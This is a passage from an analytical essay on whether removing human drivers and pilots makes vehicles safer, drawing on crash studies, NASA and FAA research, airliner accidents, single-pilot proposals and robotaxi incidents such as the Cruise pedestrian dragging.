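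Crash rates are a better test of driver assistance than drivers' glances. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes per mile for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment in 17 American states. Nissans with driver assistance ran into the back of other vehicles 62 percent less often than Nissans with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49 percent less often for those that had only collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Driver assistance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where people would seldom use it. According to IIHS (2024), one possible explanation is headlights, since the Nissans with driver assistance were more likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino examined only crashes in which a car left its lane, and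 found no significant benefit.

She concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that driver assistance was preventing crashes. Her data did not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. She also did not find that driver assistance caused crashes. Still, it is surprising that a machine that never tires, with a person there to correct it, shows no clear advantage over a person with automatic emergency braking.

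By contrast, driverless Waymo cars in the study by Teoh and colleagues had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The two results don't show that the human backup is the problem, because neither study compared the same car with and without one. Waymo's cars also have far more capable sensors and software than a 2018 Nissan, and the studies cover different roads.

### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

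Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that people supervise machines badly. Google concluded that the human backup must be removed, and Lipson and Kurman agree. They concede that a person and a machine could share the driving if each had clear and constant responsibilities, but they think carmakers are planning for duties to shift whenever the car gets into difficulty. They also expect drivers to lose skill through lack of practice, as pilots may.

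This inference assumes that no affordable design will keep people attentive, and that the machine can drive safely without them. For years, Google did not act on the second assumption. Korosec (2015), in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reported that its cars had by then covered nearly 1.3 million miles in automated mode with test drivers aboard. The company evidently trusted paid staff to supervise the car, a job it thought commuters could not do. Uber's experience shows that pay and training are not enough, but Uber kept human backups after the crash. It put a second operator in each car and began to monitor the operators' attention in real time.

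Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, instead want automation that keeps the driver engaged. One method is to let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allowed this were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most people nervous. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB called for driver monitoring that detects distraction better and for federal performance standards.

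These researchers assume that drivers can stay alert while doing less of the work, and that alert drivers will prevent more crashes than they cause. The evidence for the first assumption is still weak. The steering result is based on what people said they would do, and owners who like to steer may have chosen cars that let them. A system that demands constant involvement is also harder to sell, because it gives drivers less of the relief that Google's commuters enjoyed.

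Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks his own field shares the designers' mistake. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument from automation to training, procedures and design. They argue that all of these treat the variability of human behaviour as a fault to control, when it keeps imperfect systems running. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitor's display before every heart operation to follow changes in blood pressure, a need the monitor's designers had not foreseen.

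They also reject the idea that a machine can replace a person without affecting anything else. That is possible only when the parts of a system do not interact, and drivers behave differently once the car steers itself. Designers end up planning for an imaginary worker who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary". Uber needed an operator like this, who would sit through many uneventful laps and then save a life within two to four seconds.

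The criticism applies to strict driver monitoring as well as to driverless cars, since a camera that keeps drivers' eyes on the road is also meant to make people behave like reliable components. But Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not count how often human variability prevents accidents and how often it causes them. Anaesthetists are also highly trained and active throughout an operation, so it doesn't follow from their example that a commuter who has been reading email will improvise well.

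Reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the machine is the backup, avoids most of these difficulties. Automatic emergency braking works this way. The machine does the tedious watching, the driver stays in practice, and nobody has to take over at short notice. Bainbridge considered something similar in the last part of her paper, where she discussed computers that advise people and limit the effects of their errors. The 49 percent reduction among the Nissans Cicchino studied is stronger evidence of safety than anything she found for driver assistance. But it applies to only one type of crash, and investigators concluded that the two Fords' emergency braking probably could not handle stationary cars at night and at freeway speed.

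## Would airliners be safer without pilots?

The fourth premise, that little of value is lost by removing the person, is easier to test in the air than on the road. Computers already do much of the flying on an airliner, but two trained professionals still sit at the controls. Observers sometimes ride with them on ordinary flights, and recorders store what the aircraft does. If people prevent accidents that a machine would not, airline flights should provide evidence of it.

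The case for removing pilots, like the case for removing drivers, starts from the share of accidents that involve human error. Researchers have put that share as high as 80 percent in aviation. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues objected that planners had used this figure to justify a future with few or no human operators. They cited Uber, which hoped to run air taxis. In 2016 the company argued that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. The researchers were also questioning their employer's plans, since NASA had agreed to explore air taxis with Uber and NASA's own strategy proposed giving machines some tasks that people did at the time.

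Like the 94 percent figure for car crashes, the 80 percent figure counts accidents in which somebody made a mistake, whatever else went wrong. It also leaves out every flight on which a pilot dealt with the trouble in time. Holbrook and colleagues compared this omission to a problem from the Second World War. Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until Abraham Wald pointed out that the places without holes needed it, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

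### What crews do on ordinary flights

To learn about those flights, the NASA team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport and asked each to describe something unexpected that had happened during routine work. In one account, a crew hit a bird and reported it on a shared radio frequency, which warned the aircraft behind. Other pilots described asking for a different runway, or judging a colleague's stress from his voice. The team also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience. It sorted what it heard into 17 strategies for anticipating problems, watching for them, responding and learning.

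Nine of the 12 controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified. They seldom reported these decisions, because adapting was "what they get paid to do". The reporting system also offered few ways to record them. NASA's database of voluntary safety reports had 14 categories for what went wrong and four for what a controller did about it.

Interviews depend on memory, so the team looked for the same habits in flight recorder data. It trained an algorithm on 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not, so that it could recognise the conditions that tend to come before excessive speed. On some of the normal flights, the predicted risk rose and then fell again. In one example the risk fell when the selected speed was reduced, and in another when the pilot slowed the descent. The team also mapped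 where crews leaving Barcelona tested their rudder and other control surfaces before take-off, which the rules let pilots do when they choose. On 980 departures, nearly half the crews did it while turning at one junction, after which there was only one way to the runway and navigation needed less attention.

These results show that pilots adjust their work constantly and with some skill, but they are much weaker evidence that pilots prevent accidents. The aircraft that slowed down had been following an unusually high speed setting, so its crew may have been correcting its own earlier choice. A computer could have made the same correction. The Barcelona crews were organising their workload, and a computer would not need to wait for a quiet moment to test the rudder.

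Holbrook and colleagues cite earlier research on more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 percent of the flights stayed fully within the published arrival route, even allowing a margin of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. The data did not show why the rest left the route, though storms and requests from controllers are likely reasons. Software that could only follow the published route would not fit into today's traffic.

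### 157,000 interventions for every accident

NASA's researchers later calculated the imbalance between failures and successes, and explained it to pilots in *The Important Data You Don't See* (ALPA, 2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) gives the sources. The calculation combines the 80 percent with accident figures for jets worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and an estimate that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights.

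| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe flights for each accident | | 629,000 |
| Safe flights on which pilots dealt with a malfunction | 629,000 × 0.2 | 125,800 |
| Accidents involving human error, for each accident | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interventions for each accident involving human error | 125,800 ÷ 0.8 | 157,250 |

Pilots' unions liked the result. BALPA, the British union, says that for every error contributing to an accident, other pilots intervene about 157,000 times "to keep flights safe". It adds that the true figure is probably far higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions and leaves out bad weather, conflicting traffic and the other problems crews handle.

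The arithmetic is right, but not every intervention averts an accident. The 20 percent comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and included people from manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' union. Holbrook and colleagues describe the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention". Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) are more cautious in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a review for the FAA by the government's Volpe Center. They say observers on normal flights identified malfunctions as a threat to managing the flight path in 20 percent of cases. Many of these threats must have been minor.

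Another of the working group's figures supports this suspicion. Malfunctions were a factor in 15 percent of the accidents it studied, which is no higher than the percentage of normal flights that have malfunctions. If malfunctions often brought aircraft close to disaster, they should be more common in accidents than on normal flights. But crews may handle serious malfunctions so well that few become accidents, and the two percentages are consistent with either explanation. They are also measured slightly differently, and the 15 percent represents only about four of 26 accidents.

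The comparison is also lopsided because it counts every intervention, however small, but only the errors that contributed to an accident. Pilots make many mistakes on flights that land safely. Claims Journal (2013) reported that the working group found cases of crews typing the wrong information into the guidance system and flying the wrong path. Counting harmless errors too would lower the ratio of interventions to errors a great deal.

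The number is more useful as a threshold. Let *q* be the share of these malfunctions that would have ended in an accident with no pilot aboard. There are 125,800 malfunctions for each accident today, so removing pilots would add 125,800 × *q* accidents, which form part of *r* in the algebra of the removal argument. Removing pilots could prevent at most 0.8 accidents, and only if the machine avoided every accident involving human error and caused no new ones of its own. Even with such a machine, removing pilots would reduce accidents only if 125,800 × *q* were less than 0.8.

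| *q* | Accidents added | Total, for each accident today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 157,250 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

If one malfunction in a million needs a human to prevent an accident, pilotless airliners could have two thirds fewer accidents than piloted ones. If one in ten thousand does, they would have almost 13 times as many. None of the studies behind the calculation measured this proportion, *q*. But the threshold above which pilotless airliners would be less safe is very low, which favours the pilots. A machine that handled 99.99 percent of malfunctions would still not be good enough if the rest ended in accidents.

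The value of *q* also depends on the machine. Chandra and colleagues read 20 incident reports that pilots had filed, and some of the problems look easy to automate. One crew got a hydraulic warning and turned off a pump as the handbook directed, which a computer could also do. Another crew switched on the anti-ice system and immediately lost several instruments and control panel functions. The handbook neither explained this nor offered a remedy, so a program that only followed the handbook would have had no further instructions. The pilots flew by hand and diverted.

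### The missing flight engineer

Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who watched the engines. Automatic monitoring took over most of that job when airlines moved to crews of two, and flying did not become more dangerous as a result. The working group wrote in 2013 that the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been.

Chandra and colleagues describe a 1998 study by American and European aerospace manufacturers' associations, which found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but that accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded wrongly were as frequent per departure as before. Crews therefore seemed to be responding wrongly to a larger share of malfunctions. Part of the explanation may be that pilots no longer began their careers as flight engineers, a job that had made them experts on engine trouble. This resembles Bainbridge's warning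 about skills that fade when a machine does the work, except that the newer pilots had never acquired the skills.

NASA has tried to measure a pilot's contribution more directly by removing one from the crew. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* describes a test in a Boeing 737-800 simulator in which the airspeed information failed during flight. The researchers varied the crew size and used different pilots for each size, so that nobody could learn from an earlier attempt with a larger or smaller crew. Comparing the groups gives an estimate of what the additional pilot contributes.

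This design is better than counting interventions because it compares the same failure with more and fewer people present, but it cannot measure what the last pilot adds. Measuring that would require a group of flights with no pilot, and a 737 has no system that can replace its pilots. A simulator can also reproduce only failures that somebody has thought of.

### Five emergencies

The FAA selected five accidents for Chandra and colleagues to examine. In each, equipment failed or behaved unexpectedly and the crew had to deal with several warnings at once.

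| Flight | What went wrong | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Software reacted to false sensor data and twice put the aircraft into a sudden descent | Flew by hand and diverted | 12 serious injuries |
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | Birds knocked out both engines at about 2,800 feet | Landed on the Hudson River | 5 serious injuries |
| Qantas 32, 2010 | An engine failed and cut the wiring to other systems | Worked through warnings for 50 minutes, then landed | No injuries |
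| Lion Air 610, 2018 | A faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly | Started a checklist but could not finish it | Everyone on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Another faulty sensor set off the same software | Pulled back on the controls and tried four times to engage the autopilot | Everyone on board died |

The Hudson landing is the best-known argument for keeping pilots. The crew had no checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, so they used one written for high altitude, which was too long to finish in time. Meanwhile, the captain compared places to land and chose the river. A computer might have worked out faster which runways the aircraft could glide to. But it could have chosen the river only if its designers had allowed for landing on water, and even the crew's training for water landings had assumed one working engine.

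On Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, the damage was so widespread that new warnings kept appearing while the pilots were still dealing with earlier ones. They tried to understand each instruction from the aircraft's monitoring system before carrying it out, and eventually began to doubt the instructions. This is good evidence that people can manage a failure too complex for the system meant to guide them. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary crew could do, because the flight had five pilots on board, including a check captain who was assessing the captain and a supervisor who was assessing the check captain.

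Qantas 72 matters most for the fourth premise, because the pilots were coping with an error by the machine. The captain never found out during the flight why the Airbus A330 had dived, but he still found a safe way to fly it. He noticed that his display disagreed with the first officer's, relied on the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and flew cautiously in case the aircraft dived again. In a pilotless A330, the software that had caused the dives would have remained in control. The crew could not prevent the injuries, though, and many of the people on board were not wearing seat belts when the aircraft dropped.

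### The 737 MAX crashes

The trouble on both Boeing 737 MAX flights also began with false readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air. A single faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again after the pilots recovered. The Lion Air crew had no training on MCAS. As several warnings sounded, the captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but the first officer could not remember its first steps and had trouble finding the page.

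On the aircraft's previous flight, Lion Air 43, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely. The captain noticed that the two pilots' displays disagreed and chose to fly by hand. Human backup therefore saved this aircraft once and failed on the next flight. Judging pilots by only the crash or only the rescue would underrate or overrate them.

The crashes also show what happens when designers count on a quick human response. FAA guidance for flight tests, quoted by Chandra and colleagues, allows three seconds between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction in the cruise and correcting it. In a 1997 simulator experiment by Beringer and Harris, 25 private pilots faced a fault that kept driving the nose up. They took 10.5 seconds on average to respond and 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that stopped it. They were not airline pilots, and their times, unlike the FAA's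 allowance, included noticing the fault. Still, one faulty sensor should not be able to create an emergency that depends on such a quick response.

Supporters of removing pilots can point out that MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle as pilots expected, so a pilotless aircraft would not have needed it. But a computer flying the aircraft would also have needed to know the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and would have received the same false reading. It would have been safe only if its designers had made it compare several sensors and reject the faulty one. Boeing could have designed MCAS to do the same, and did so after the crashes.

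Chandra and colleagues concluded that experience helped crews and that time pressure made their task harder, but warned that five accidents are too few for firm conclusions. The 20 incident reports suggest that pilots seldom repair anything in flight. Crews had difficulty working out what was wrong in about half of them. In nearly all, they could not fix the fault and diverted, turned back or carried on to the destination with it. Landing soon is often the right decision, and a computer could also make it.

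An earlier study of 107 emergencies and abnormal events, which they summarise, is less favourable to pilots. Crews handled only about a quarter of the events well. They did well in emergencies they had trained for but were often poorly prepared for others. This weakens the argument that pilots are valuable mainly because they can cope with the unforeseen, although pilots may be more likely to file a report when something has gone badly.

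### When pilots make things worse

The opposite case is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. According to Reliabilityweb's *Where Do Failures Originate*, the two control sticks on an Airbus do not move together, so the other pilot could not feel what his colleague was doing. The aircraft fell for about three and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

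The aircraft's only fault was its blocked sensors, which recovered within about a minute. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged. A computer can easily do that if it is programmed to, so a pilotless aircraft with that programming would probably have done better on this flight.

The automation disengaged, however, because its designers expected people to take over whenever the speed readings became unreliable. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and near a storm, at a height where they rarely did so. The crash is therefore evidence against using people as the backup when automation cannot handle a situation, as well as against pilots. A better machine or a better-prepared crew could have prevented it.

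*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. They included a United Airlines jet that lost its normal flight controls in 1989 and an Air Transat flight that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001. Nadine Sarter, the engineer who argued for keeping a driver in the car, and her colleagues found that pilots recognised when a checklist did not fit the circumstances and worked out new solutions by trial and error when there was no checklist. They expect aircraft to keep needing people to deal with hidden faults in hardware and software, failures that designers did not anticipate, and floods of alarms from closely connected systems.

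Sarter and colleagues chose these accidents because the pilots had done well, so the accidents show what crews can achieve but not how often they achieve it. The study also compares some of them with similar emergencies that ended in disaster, such as TransAsia 235 in Taiwan in 2015, when one engine lost power and the crew shut down the working one. Crews make both rescues and blunders, so to decide between people and machines, researchers would need to know how often each happens and what a machine would have done instead.

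### One pilot in the cruise

For large airliners, the practical dispute is whether one pilot can do some of the work now done by two. Manufacturers proposed to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Very long flights now carry extra pilots so that each pilot can rest. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) say in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the regulator, that the aim is to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights.

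Pilots are already allowed to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but they must then wait another 20 before taking control, to get over the grogginess. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious faults and no bad weather ahead. If any of that changed, the lone pilot would wake the other.

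The researchers tested this in simulators of an Airbus A320 and an A350. Crews struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had been out of the loop for so long. In the A320 experiment, grogginess had no measurable effect on how well crews performed. The researchers still advised allowing for it, since earlier studies had found that it can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants in the A350 experiment found it hard to keep to the waiting period. They thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit by during an emergency until a timer ran out.

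The researchers could not judge much of the technology that would support a lone pilot, because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA concluded that with current cockpits, the same level of safety as with two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not establish that flying with one pilot in the cruise is dangerous, but the regulator was right to put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, since flying with two pilots has such a good record.

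EASA named five problems: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. All but the loss of cross-checks come from having a human body. A supporter of the removal argument could reply that these are reasons to remove both pilots, which would be fair if a machine could already do the whole job. Until then, a lone pilot still has these human weaknesses but no colleague to notice them. That makes a one-person cockpit a poor halfway stage, much like a car that steers itself while its owner is supposed to watch.

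### What manufacturers and unions stand to gain

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further. It wants a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and it intends to first gain experience with it on two-pilot flights. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) linked the pause to strong opposition from unions and expected Airbus to continue its own research. EASA said the result was in line with its expectations.

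Manufacturers have a commercial interest, because an aircraft that needs fewer pilots is cheaper to run and so easier to sell. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that flight safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal. Pilots have an interest too. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, called the idea of flying with fewer pilots "insane", and his union helped to start an international campaign named Safety Starts with Two. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which has joined the campaign, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" on its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*. The federation is defending jobs as well as safety, and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and control towers will be next.

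Some of the unions' own evidence helps the other side. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77 percent of the pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey had microsleeps, or moments of involuntary sleep, in the cockpit during the previous four weeks. A union campaigning about fatigue has reason to publicise a high number, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Even a much lower figure would be a good reason not to leave one pilot alone, but also a reason to doubt that two pilots are always watching.

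Regulators have recently tightened crew requirements for some business jets while preparing for more AI in the cockpit. Htin (2026) reported in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* that on September 29, 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European regulator was working towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

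### Aircraft that land themselves

In small aircraft, a machine can already take over from a pilot who becomes unable to fly. Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, announces itself over the radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. According to the operator, they left the system in control because they were dealing with cloud, icing and mountains as well as the loss of pressure.

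Here Autoland is a backup for the pilot, as automatic emergency braking is for a driver. The landing is evidence that a computer can fly an aircraft to a runway in poor conditions, but it was a single flight, and the engines and controls were working. Autoland would not have helped US Airways 1549, which had lost engine power and had no runway within easy reach.

Aircraft with no pilot on board have also begun to fly. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, for about 12 minutes with no one inside, while a pilot supervised from a control centre. The month before, China had certified the EH216-S, an electric air taxi made by EHang that carries two passengers and no pilot. In March 2025 China licensed the first companies to sell rides in the EH216-S, beginning with short sightseeing trips. Uber departed from its own recommendation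 in 2020, when it sold its air taxi business to Joby Aviation, which designed its first aircraft for a pilot.

A short flight over a park has a far narrower operating domain than an airline route, with less weather, less traffic and fewer things that can break. Cargo aircraft put no passengers at risk, so they are a sensible place to start. But success with either would reveal little about *q* for an airliner with hundreds of people on board, hours from the nearest runway.

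Counting accidents would eventually show whether pilotless airliners were as safe as those with pilots, but it would take millions of flights. If a new pilotless airliner had one accident in every 629,000 flights, like today's jets, the chance that it would complete *N* flights without an accident would be about *e*^(−*N*/629,000), where *e* is about 2.718. This falls to 5 percent when *N* reaches about 1.9 million. The fleet would therefore have to make 1.9 million flights without an accident before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was at least as safe as aircraft with pilots. For fatal accidents, which Holbrook and colleagues put at about two in every 10 million flights, it would have to make 15 million flights without one. A thousand aircraft, each carrying passengers on four flights a day, would need about 16 months to reach the first total and ten years to reach the second.

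## Can programmed behaviour replace human adaptability?

The pilots who landed on the Hudson had to improvise. Drivers improvise too, on a smaller scale, when a police officer waves them through a red light or a mattress falls off the lorry in front. Critics of driverless cars argue that no program can improvise as well as people do, and their argument has four steps.

1. A designer's rules and a machine's training data cover only some of the situations a car will meet.
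2. Roads keep producing others.
3. People usually cope with these because they understand what is going on.
4. A machine lacks that understanding, so it will fail in some situations where a person would not.

If the objection is right, removing the driver loses something of value, contrary to the fourth premise of the removal argument. The resulting crashes add to *r*, the crashes that happen because no person was there to avert them. But the four steps contain no numbers. A car could fail in strange situations and still be safer than a person overall, if such situations are rare enough or the failures cause little harm.

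In a 2014 article, Mary Cummings and Jason Ryan wrote that automation in vehicles is "inherently brittle" and can account only for what its designers programmed it to consider. Cummings attached the article to her Senate testimony, *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), where she gave the example of a traffic policeman's gestures, which self-driving cars could not then follow. She wanted regulators to have the cars tested in extreme conditions, which engineers call corner cases, and did not think test miles in California or southern Texas were enough.

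### From Fitts's list to the left turn

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before driverless cars. In 1951 a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council, listed what each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
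| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from examples to general conclusions | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A driver needs abilities from both columns of the list. Braking quickly belongs on the right, with the strengths of machines, and judging whether a man at the kerb is about to step out belongs on the left, with the strengths of people. The 1951 report compared people only with "present-day machines", and several entries have since become doubtful, because software now recognises patterns in pictures and machine learning is a form of induction. Whether machines can improvise and exercise judgement is still disputed, and those two abilities together come close to what adaptability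 means. The report's comparison does not show that a machine could never improvise.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that much of human intelligence is know-how that people cannot state as facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, later described five stages in learning a skill, with driving as one of their examples. A novice changes gear at a fixed speed taught by an instructor. A more experienced driver also listens to the engine. An expert who approaches a bend on a wet day feels that the car is going too fast and eases off the accelerator without calculating.

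On this account, an instructor who wrote down everything the expert could explain would produce something like the novice's rules, and a computer that followed them would drive like a permanent beginner. Adding more rules would not help much, because somebody has to decide which facts matter in each situation, and any rule for deciding that needs another rule about when to apply it. Dreyfus thought experts avoid this regress because they see the situation as a whole and the important things stand out.

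The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a similar argument about jobs in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They held that computers replace people where someone can write the work down as rules, and they doubted that driving was such work. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour. Their doubt looked reasonable in March 2004, when the most successful car in DARPA's first desert race covered less than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course.

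### What Google's cars refuted

Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on city streets and freeways with test drivers on board. Levy and Murnane had assumed that a computer can do only what somebody can write down, but a skill that is hard to write as rules may be quite easy to learn from data. An engineer who cannot explain how to recognise a pedestrian can give a program a million labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels.

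In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. ALVINN learned to keep the van on the road from a few minutes of recordings of a person driving, without anyone writing a rule for finding the edge of the road.

Good drivers stay in their lane, so Pomerleau's recordings contained almost no examples of a van drifting out of it, and the network could not learn how to steer back. He got round this by shifting the camera images so that the van appeared to be off course. This difficulty helps the critics, because although learning had removed the need for rules, a person still had to notice what the data lacked.

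Google's early cars were not a pure test of learning either, because they combined learned recognition with hand-written driving rules and detailed maps that the company had made in advance. The economist David Autor argued in 2014 that these maps made the cars much less adaptable than they seemed. He had a point. The cars disproved the claim that computers cannot drive because nobody can write the rules, but they did not settle whether a car can cope with a scene unlike anything in its rules, maps or training data.

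In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared something of people's bodies and concerns. The dispute then became one that evidence could settle, by showing how often cars meet something new on the road and what they do when that happens.

### How often something new turns up

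Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Good published it in 1953, and statisticians now call it the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose that a company logs every odd event its cars meet and sorts the events into kinds, such as fallen trees or funeral processions. If *N* is the number of events in the log and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, then

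chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

An event picked at random from the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the others if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of *N*₁ of the *N* events. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, so the chance that it will be new is about *N*₁/*N*.

If a kind of event has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *N* events and then turns up next is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it turns up exactly once in *N* + 1 events is (*N* + 1) times as large. Adding up both chances over all kinds gives the same ratio, so the chance that the next event is of a new kind equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *N* + 1 events, divided by *N* + 1.

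In an invented example, a company's log of ten events contains four mattresses, three loose dogs, one fallen tree, one funeral procession and one runaway shopping trolley. Three of the ten events are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 30 percent. A company with a longer log will face new kinds less often.

| | Small fleet | The same company later, with ten times as many cars |
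|---|---|---|
| Odd events in the log | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 400 | 1,300 |
| Chance that the next event is new | 4% | 1.3% |
| Odd events per day | 50 | 500 |
| New kinds per day | 2 | 6.5 |

As the company gains experience, each event its vehicles encounter is less likely to be of a new kind. But its fleet has grown faster than that likelihood has fallen, so the company now encounters more new kinds of event each day than before. This happens when there are a great many rare kinds of event, as there seem to be on roads.

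A large fleet also encounters rare events often. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers about 670,000 miles daily, roughly what a person driving 13,000 miles a year covers in 52 years. Something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime would then happen somewhere in the fleet about once a day.

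The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its log, since an officer directing traffic in the rain could count as a new kind of situation or an old one. It also assumes that the cars will keep driving in the same conditions. A log from city streets is a poor guide to freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public in November 2025. Nor is a new situation necessarily dangerous, because a car can stop for an object it cannot identify. The arithmetic supports the claim that roads keep producing new situations, but only events on the road can show whether driverless cars fail in them.

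### The robotaxi that pulled over

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again and dragged her to the kerb at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped for good only when it detected a problem with the movement of its wheels.

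A human driver would not have needed to see the pedestrian's legs to realise that she was probably under the car, because she had been in front of it a moment earlier and had vanished. Anyone who understood that would not have driven on. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have stopped to investigate.

The crash is the strongest single case for the adaptability objection. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it caused terrible harm that a human driver would probably have avoided. However, part of the failure was in perception. If the software had kept track of the woman, a simple rule against moving while somebody is under the car would have been enough, without any improvisation.

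Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At 150 miles a day per car, a fleet of Waymo's present size would cover 10 million miles in about 15 days. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before the changed software had been tested in driverless service.

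### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must generally wait until it stops signalling, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove past it with the arm still out.

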